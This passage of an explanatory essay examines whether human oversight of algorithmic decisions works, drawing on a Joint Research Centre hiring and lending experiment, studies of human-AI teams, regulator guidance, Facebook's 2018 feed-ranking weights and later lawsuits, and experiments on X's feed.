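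In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries chose among these applicants online. Each saw 12 pairs and picked one person from each to hire or lend to. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic AI. Their choices affected their pay. A recruiter received four points for each sum the chosen applicant had solved, minus a wage of 100 points, so an applicant who had solved 60 sums earned the recruiter 140 points, or about €6. A banker received whatever the borrower had returned.

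The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, so a participant could see, for example, that being a woman had lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on it would not. Participants therefore had much of what Article 14 requires: output they could interpret, the power to overrule the AI every time and, in the generic group, a warning about its main defect.

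### Advice that people barely followed

Even when the two applicants' grades were as far apart as the experiment allowed, participants picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

| Participants | Average result of their choices | Average result if they had followed the AI |
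|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109 points returned | – |
| Bankers, generic AI | 110 points | 120 points |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107 points | 115 points |
| Recruiters, no AI | 59 sums solved | – |
| Recruiters, generic AI | 60 sums | 65 sums |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 60 sums | 61 sums |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Access to the AI did not improve their results, though following its recommendations would have.

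This evidence is limited. The models graded the same 528 people whose results they had been trained on, with no separate test group, so the right-hand column probably makes the AI look better than it is. The stakes were also small. A banker lost about ten points on average, worth 43 cents, by ignoring the generic AI. And the participants had no information about an applicant beyond what the AI had, unlike the German adviser, who knew that a customer had a severance payment and a pension coming.

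The team's shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would help. Article 14 names the opposite tendency, automation bias, but not algorithm aversion. The Commission's public summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), correctly states that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair, but a reader could easily take this to mean that they usually followed it.

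### What happened to women and Italians

Participants who decided without AI favoured women and Germans on average, though the bankers among them showed no preference by gender or nationality. The generic AI gave men much better grades than women and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians, and participants who saw its advice made choices that disadvantaged women and Italians. With the fair AI, the disadvantage for men disappeared, but the bias in favour of Germans remained.

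Advice that people barely followed could still do this because a weak influence adds up if it always goes in the same direction. If 55 of every 100 choices go to the recommended applicant, over 10,000 choices the recommended applicants get 1,000 more places than the others, though no single decision looks suspicious. Gaudeul and colleagues also estimated the effect of each grade separately and found that the grade for nationality clearly moved choices towards Germans, while the grade for gender had only a marginal effect. The evidence that the generic AI spread its bias is therefore stronger for nationality.

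Before they saw any applicants, only 17% of participants said that gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said the same about nationality. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. Their choices reflected these preferences, and some participants overrode the fair AI to satisfy them.

The researchers also tested whether a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. An accurate AI reports the true gap of 1, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the employer has to guess. If he mistakenly guesses 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, he sees a gap of 3 and hires her. The experiment found no sign of this effect. Participants' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

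In the table, the generic AI's advice was worth about five points more per loan than the fair AI's, so a lender who cared only about repayment would prefer it. Whether to give up those five points depends on the lender's aim, which no reviewer of single cases can settle. EU law prohibits such discrimination, but the overseers in the experiment earned more if they chose better payers.

### What the professionals said

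The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards and held group sessions with them. These participants had volunteered, so people interested in the subject were probably over-represented. They were broadly positive about AI. They were willing to let it analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge "soft" qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They believed they were better than an AI at judging each case on its merits. Professionals had done no better than chance in the experiment, but they had also lacked the kind of case detail they said they relied on.

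The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employers and of society. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. An overseer who sees her job this way may correct errors that cost the bank money but leave a profitable, discriminatory rule in place. The Act lets her reverse a result, but her employer decides whether doing so helps or harms her career.

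Participants also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Without that feedback, they could not tell whether the AI deserved more trust than their own judgement. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI, which the Act leaves to providers and deployers to work out.

### When a person improves on the machine

A 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone helps to show how far this result generalises. It pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came in tasks where people had to choose between options. Results were significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but few of the experiments studied these.

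The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they managed only 69%. People who are worse than the AI at a task also tend to be bad at recognising when it is wrong, so they overrule it in the wrong cases. In another experiment, people alone classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%, because the people knew enough about birds to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

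The meta-analysis undercuts the idea that adding a person to a good model automatically improves its decisions. But oversight may still be worthwhile for reasons other than average accuracy. A lender, for example, might accept slightly more defaults in return for fewer refusals that nobody can justify.

People can also go wrong by trusting a machine too much. In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School reported three experiments in which participants solved reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after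 errors. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer instead of thinking the problem through. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done changed their performance but did not remove the pattern.

The puzzles had right answers that most participants could have worked out, and the assistant offered a solution that saved them the effort. The recruiters and bankers were judging people, which they believed they did well, and the AI gave them only a row of plus and minus signs. These differences may explain why one group followed the AI's advice while the other dismissed it, but this is a guess because no experiment has varied them one at a time. Still, a training course that only warns against trusting AI too much could make people like those bankers worse overseers.

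In one well-known case, staff did catch a machine's mistakes. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined these cases in 2020 and found that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval. The screeners had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

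So the Allegheny screeners had the independent information that the Joint Research Centre's participants lacked. Human review looks most promising where the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, or is better at that kind of judgement, and later finds out which of them was right. A loan officer has such information about the man who was about to retire. She probably has none about an ordinary applicant whose whole file is already in the model, and her review may only add her own prejudices.

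### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that if people often fail at oversight, a law requiring it could do too little good and also cause harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful".

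Green objects that the first kind of rule encourages agencies to add a person who rubber-stamps the results. The second depends on officials using their discretion well, and he cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have regularly overridden risk scores to detain people whom the algorithm recommended for release, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The third kind of rule requires reviewers who understand the algorithm, can overrule it and don't rely on it too much. But many officials can already overrule their algorithms, and Green thinks the evidence shows they tend to do it badly.

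His second criticism is that these rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, a widely used risk score for criminal defendants, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and advised staff to override it where appropriate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted the score's use in sentencing because it expected judges to exercise discretion. Nobody had to show that judges could recognise a bad score. If a judge relied on one and got a sentence wrong, the blame would fall on the judge, much as it fell on the operators at Three Mile Island.

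Green proposes moving the main check on government algorithms from the individual overseer to the institution, without banning the algorithms or letting them run unsupervised. The check would have two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to produce evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency would have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

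Green's proposal raises questions that Article 14 does not address, such as whether anyone should be predicting a given outcome at all. It would also shift the burden of proof from the rejected applicant, who must now show that review failed in her case, to the agency, which would have to show beforehand that review works.

Green's proposal also has difficulties. Evidence about how staff use a system is hard to get before they use it, so an agency would need trials like the Joint Research Centre's, which can miss how staff behave when the cases and consequences are real. Delay does harm wherever officials deciding alone are worse than the algorithm, and Green cites studies in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants. A vote can also lend legitimacy to a bad system, especially if most voters will never be subject to it. Finally, the scheme is designed for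 governments, and a private bank has no electorate, so a regulator would have to stand in for one.

Green also reads the evidence somewhat too pessimistically. He mentions the Allegheny finding but treats it as an exception. If the screeners succeeded because of what they knew and could look up, an agency could try to give other overseers similar knowledge and access to information.

### Time, training, authority and a usable screen

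The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes that more hopeful view. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) treats failures of oversight as problems of design and organisation that providers and deployers can fix. Much of the paper still reads like support for Green, because it lists mistaken assumptions about oversight and gives a case of failure for each.

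One assumption is that overseers have the authority to decide. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Another assumption is that people and machines naturally complement each other. Boeing expected the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser system to handle routine adjustments while pilots dealt with anything unusual. The pilots had too little training and information to overrule it in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed.

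To prevent problems like these, operators need training, enough time to react, a clear role and real authority to depart from the machine's advice. The screen should show how confident the system is and explain its output in a way that prompts the operator to think. The system should also recognise cases it cannot handle and pass them to a person. For instance, a program that checks welfare claims could stop when a claimant's income records contradict what she declared.

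The experiments suggest that these measures are necessary but may not be enough. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see the reasons for each grade, had complete authority and had no tight deadline, yet they did no better than chance. Experience doesn't reliably protect people from an AI's mistakes either. The EDPS cites a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, in which even the most experienced became less accurate when the AI suggested a wrong result.

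The EDPS's definitions bring it closer to Green than its optimism suggests. It calls human oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. To show that it met that standard, a bank would have to compare decisions made with and without its reviewers, or plant known errors among the files and count how many the reviewers found. Listing the reviewers' qualifications would not be enough. Green would require such evidence before an agency starts using a system. The Act requires deployers to monitor a system once it is running, but Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require them to measure whether their overseers improve outcomes.

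### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked into how employers use automated recruitment tools, which typically analyse written applications or skills tests and score how well each candidate fits the job. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose whom to take forward. The evidence the regulator saw indicated that in practice the tools were often making the decisions.

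In the ICO's case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She is trained to review everyone, but because there are many applications, she reads the green candidates closely, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. She makes a real decision about whom to hire, but the software's score determines whom she rejects, even though she clicks the button.

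The traffic light in German banks carries the same risk. The manager also gets no feedback on the candidates rated red that might lead her to distrust the score, just as a bank never sees which refused applicants would have repaid.

Employers told the ICO that managers had to review the scores, but could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying on them too heavily. People also designed the tool and chose its weights, but the ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement in a decision, because it happens long before any particular candidate applies. That is a sensible test of whether somebody considered a given applicant, although the weights, like a bank's threshold, affect the outcome more than the manager's click does.

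Under the ICO's guidance, employers can have every candidate, including those with low scores, considered by a person with the authority and competence to change the result. Or they can accept that the software decides, and apply the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions. Under the second option, rejected candidates at least learn that software rejected them. An employer that claims to do the first could check its own records for how many red files its managers opened, how long they spent on them, and whether they ever moved one forward.

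## Facebook's 2018 change to what its feed rewards

Facebook's News Feed is the personal scroll of posts where its nearly three billion users spent most of their time on the platform in 2021. Nobody could review every item in it, whereas a hiring manager can open the files that her software rates red. People instead steer the feed by deciding what the software should reward. In January 2018 the company, now called Meta, changed those rewards. It expected users to spend somewhat less time on Facebook, and the change had results that many of its own staff did not want.

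Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, leaked in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) and *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) explain the ranking in the most detail. The documents are candid, but many come from "integrity" teams, whose job was to find and reduce harmful content, so they cover failures more than successes.

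### How the software orders posts

When someone opens the app, the software considers the posts she could see from friends, groups and pages. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. In simplified form, if P is a probability and w a weight,

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reaction) × P(reaction) + w(comment) × P(comment) + …

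The software learns to make the predictions from past behaviour, and Facebook has said that it can draw on more than 10,000 signals. People choose the weights, and if they raise the weight for comments, every post likely to start a discussion moves up in every feed, in more than 100 languages. The full score also includes technical factors, such as the strength of the user's internet connection, and factors that count against a post.

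### Why Facebook switched to "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of its product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described the aim as less "consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (2018). The feed already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. Mosseri explained that the software would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and show those higher. Posts from publishers and brands, except advertisements, would get less space, Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More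 Meaningful'* (2018).

Zuckerberg said publicly that the change was meant to improve users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought the time they did spend would be more valuable and that this would help the business in the long run.

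The company had another, less publicised reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Managers feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later admitted that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why", though they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem.

The two reasons for the change, users' well-being and engagement, are compatible, since people may well leave an app that makes them miserable. But Facebook could measure engagement by counting clicks and comments, while finding out whether users were better off would have meant asking them. The change succeeded on engagement. Tests in August 2018 found that time on the platform had fallen, as predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. A research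 note from November 2019 also credited the new measure with quickly helping engagement, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. However, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

### One point, five points, thirty points

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook gave each type of action a point value. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

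Facebook used these points to measure the success of the change, so they may not match the ranking weights exactly. But Merrill and Oremus found similar numbers in the ranking formula itself. From 2017, it counted an emoji reaction as five likes and a reply to a post as up to 30.

In an invented example that ignores the multipliers, 2,000 people see each of two posts. Post A, a photograph of a new baby, gets 200 likes and 4 long comments. Post B, a taunt about a local election, gets 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and 30 long comments.

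Post A: 200 × 1 + 4 × 30 = 320 points

Post B: 40 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 30 × 30 = 1,040 points

If every response counted equally, A would win by 204 to 90. The weights put B far ahead.

The software has to rank posts before the next user responds to them. Suppose it predicts that she will behave like the first 2,000 users. Post A then has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a long comment, for a score of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 points. Post B has a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of an angry reaction and a 1.5% chance of a long comment, for a score of 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.52 points. The taunt (B) therefore appears above the baby post (A) in her feed.

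Comments are a reasonable proxy for meaningful exchange in the cases the designers had in mind, such as friends consoling someone whose dog has died. But 30 people insulting one another under post B earn it as many points as 30 people offering sympathy would. The multipliers could give friends' comments more weight than strangers', but they applied equally when the friends were quarrelling.

### Publishers and parties learn what works

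In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

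Peretti had a commercial interest, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But political parties had told Facebook similar things. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make them, but "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on the platform.

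This is an example of Goodhart's law, because comments became a worse sign of a worthwhile conversation once publishers and politicians wrote posts to attract them. The measure also still had its original flaw, which would have favoured post B even if the post's author had not known about the new ranking.

These accounts are plausible but don't establish how much of the anger the ranking caused. Political parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own hostility. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a firm that found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose 43% over 15 months. Those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which could have caused the increase on their own.

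Facebook's own research gives stronger evidence. The company's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and in 2019 they found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts and misinformation. They also tried different weights and observed how the feed changed, which comes closer to showing cause and effect.

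The change also had benefits. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. According to the documents, the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

### Changing the points for anger

Staff had suspected a problem with emoji reactions early on. One warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible. Users also meant different things by the angry button. Zuckerberg once publicly encouraged people to use it to show they disliked a post, though the software would then show them more like it.

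In July 2019 employees began to circulate a proposal to cut the value of several reactions, including the angry one, to that of a like or to nothing. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four points because they were safer. Someone stopped the plan at the last minute. Merrill and Oremus do not say who, but they quote a staff member who explained that caution had won and Facebook would not distinguish between emotions. The caution had some basis, since another employee had pointed out that anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Reducing the value of anger worldwide is a political choice, but giving every emotion five points was also a choice with political effects.

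The company eventually changed the values. The right-hand column applies the new values to post B, assuming a long comment is still worth 30 points.

| Period | Angry reaction | "Love" reaction | Post B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1,040 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 1,020 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 970 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 940 |

Post A scores 320 points throughout, still far below post B even when angry reactions count for zero. Post A would then overtake post B only if a long comment were worth about six points or less. The change matters more for a post that people react to without commenting. A post with 40 likes and 60 angry reactions would have scored 340 in 2017, just above post A, and would now score 40.

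When Facebook set the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the platform did not change. Staff had been proposing the change for over a year before Facebook made it.

The focus on anger can mislead, though. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post's headline because Facebook had given all five new reactions the same extra weight. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "love" about 26 times as often as "angry" (11 billion times a week against 429 million), so the extra points mostly rewarded affection. They did harm because the comparatively few angry clicks were concentrated on political and health posts that were already likely to be bad.

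The company also corrected other weights after they had caused trouble. A comment containing only a full stop counted as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up until Facebook stopped counting them in 2020. To encourage live video, Facebook had given it up to 600 times the usual weight, which helped several poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. It capped that multiplier at 60 immediately after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

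### The fix that Zuckerberg would not extend

Reshares were harder to deal with because they counted directly towards the new measure of success. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. His colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that gave a post extra points if the software predicted that people further along the chain would comment on it or share it again.

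Suppose a false story about a vaccine is unlikely to interest Anna, but her contacts would argue about it for days if she shared it. Downstream MSI would rank the story higher in her feed because of those expected arguments. In early tests, reducing this effect for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg was worried about reducing engagement.

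To increase meaningful interactions, Zuckerberg accepted in 2018 that people would spend less time on Facebook. Two years later his staff told him that the measure of those interactions was rewarding harmful posts. He would accept a fix only if it did not lower the measure much, so the flawed measure was being used to judge its own correction. His position is easier to defend for posts about hobbies or family, where a lively chain of reshares may be harmless, but by Stepanov's account Zuckerberg's condition was the effect on the measure.

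In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits.

### What the company says

Facebook disputed the larger claims about its influence. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the feed for polarisation as a whole, but it does not address the narrower finding by Facebook's own researchers that the feed's ranking weights gave bad posts more reach and gave political parties a reason to write them.

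Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has an integrity team to find and limit these exploits. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, said that MSI was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that the company continued to reduce the reach of posts that attract disproportionate anger. The integrity teams did find the problems, but they could not change the weights without the agreement of executives who were also responsible for engagement.

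### Hidden from outsiders, hidden from the authors

Facebook kept its feed's weights secret, saying it feared that publishing them would help people with bad intentions. In 2017 it told the website Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when in fact they counted five times as much. Users could not have known that an angry reaction to a post helped promote it, and nobody outside the company could argue about whether it should.

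BuzzFeed and the Spanish parties were able to game the secret formula because they posted often enough to learn from their own results what it rewarded. People without such data had to guess at the company's motives. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist in 2016, believed that talk of a "healthy" feed was a cover for reducing the reach of conservative posts. The right-wing site Breitbart did lose 46% of its traffic in early 2018, but the local forum site Topix lost 53%. If they had been able to see the formula's weights, Parscale and his critics could at least have had an informed argument.

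People can also understand an objective they wrote without knowing its effects. Facebook's engineers knew that a reaction was worth five points, but they did not know how political parties in Poland would respond, and they missed some effects of their own arithmetic. The average post scored a few hundred, and when the software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the score to push the post out of sight. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion. The safeguard did not work on those posts, because half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

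Publishing the weights Facebook used to rank posts would have ended the secrecy around them, but it would not have shown their effect on users. To measure that effect, someone has to change a weight for some users, leave it alone for others and compare what the two groups see and do. In 2018 only Facebook could run such a test on its own ranking, and the public learned its results three years later through a leak.

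By 2020, however, the researchers had measured some of the harm, reported it and proposed a remedy, so ignorance was no longer the main obstacle. Whether to accept less engagement for a better feed was then a question of aims. The person who decided it ran a company that earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue that year by selling users' attention to advertisers.

### What the trials of 2026 established

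American courts have since examined what Meta knew about its products, but none of the reported findings depends on the 2018 feed weights. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have concentrated on features such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The jury awarded the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who had used the platforms since childhood, $6 million in total. The verdict concerns what the companies knew and the harm to one person. Meta maintains that teenage mental health cannot be linked to a single app. The trial judge rejected requests to overturn the verdict, and Meta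 appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

In a New Mexico case, a jury found in September that 26 statements by Facebook and its leaders had misled users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. On 21 October the judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that many of the statements came from Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, formerly his second-in-command. Mathew found that the company had continued to make its promises after employees warned that it could not keep them. He also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wanted to let users change their privacy settings but wrote "obviously don't encourage it". Meta says it will appeal, and argues that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico had relied on the statements or suffered from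 them.

The largest trial ended before the jury could reach a verdict, when Meta settled on 26 August with a coalition of states that had accused it of addicting children and concealing the risks. Meta denied the accusations. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had testified that internal research found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. An internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature that Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, had publicly promoted. This evidence remains on the record as testimony and exhibits, not as findings.

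Reports put Meta's settlement with the states at $17 billion to $18 billion, depending partly on which states they count. The judge has approved the main agreement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. According to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can remove. Young users can also choose a feed without personalised ranking, and an independent auditor gets broad access to company information. PPC Land reported that a judge in a separate New Mexico child safety case ordered Meta to pay $567 million and limit teenagers' time on its platforms, but refused the state's request to make it redesign its recommendation algorithms. Meta therefore still sets the weights in its ordinary feed.

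Thousands of lawsuits are still pending. A second Los Angeles trial was about to open in November when Meta settled, followed a few days later by Snap, the last remaining defendant. Zuckerberg and Mosseri had been due to testify. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that early settlements spare executives from testifying and keep internal documents out of public view.

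## X's feed: what outside researchers and regulators can find out and change

Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. X offers each user two feeds. "Following" contains posts from accounts the user follows, and in 2023 it showed the newest first. "For you", the default, adds posts from other accounts and ranks all the posts by a weighted sum of the user's predicted responses, much as Facebook does.

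In 2018 only Facebook could test how a change in its ranking affected users. Several groups of academics have since run such tests on X without the company's help. They could do this because users can choose between X's two feeds, and a browser extension (a small program added to a web browser) can record or rearrange what the site sends them.

### What users say they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) compared the two feeds for 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these posts, mixed together in random order.

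The posts the algorithm picked were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average post it picked would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The posts it picked also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 standard deviations), and reading them left people feeling worse about those opponents (0.17).

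Participants also said whether they wanted more posts like each one they saw. Overall, they rated the algorithm's posts only slightly higher than the chronological feed's (0.06), and they rated its political posts lower (0.18). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Time and clicks are therefore a poor proxy for what people say they want to read about politics.

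Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so posts, using the ten they had said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore fixes one fault in the objective but may make the feed more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, they removed much of the hostility without making the feed more one-sided. With so few posts to choose from, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how such a feed would work.

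### Moving hostile posts from inside the browser

These ratings don't show whether a different feed would change how people feel about their opponents in general. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this during the US presidential campaign in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint that Science later published in revised form. Their browser extension intercepted the "For you" feed and sent it to a server, where a large language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. About three seconds later, the extension showed the posts in a new order. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

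The researchers left all feeds unchanged for three days, then intervened for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and left it unchanged for the rest. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each effect with roughly three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings about the other party. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the effects last. About 74% of participants had noticed no effect on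 their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The altered feeds did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. If that holds in larger trials, a company could reduce hostility without the loss of engagement that Zuckerberg refused to accept. But a trial of this size could miss a 1% loss, which would matter to a company that depends on advertising. Somebody also has to choose the eight attitudes, one of which is support for undemocratic candidates, and voters disagree about which candidates are undemocratic.

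### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in Nature. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the study consisted of two experiments, one for each group.

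Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. An index of all the policy and current-events questions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Among users who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how warmly they felt about the parties.

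To see what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
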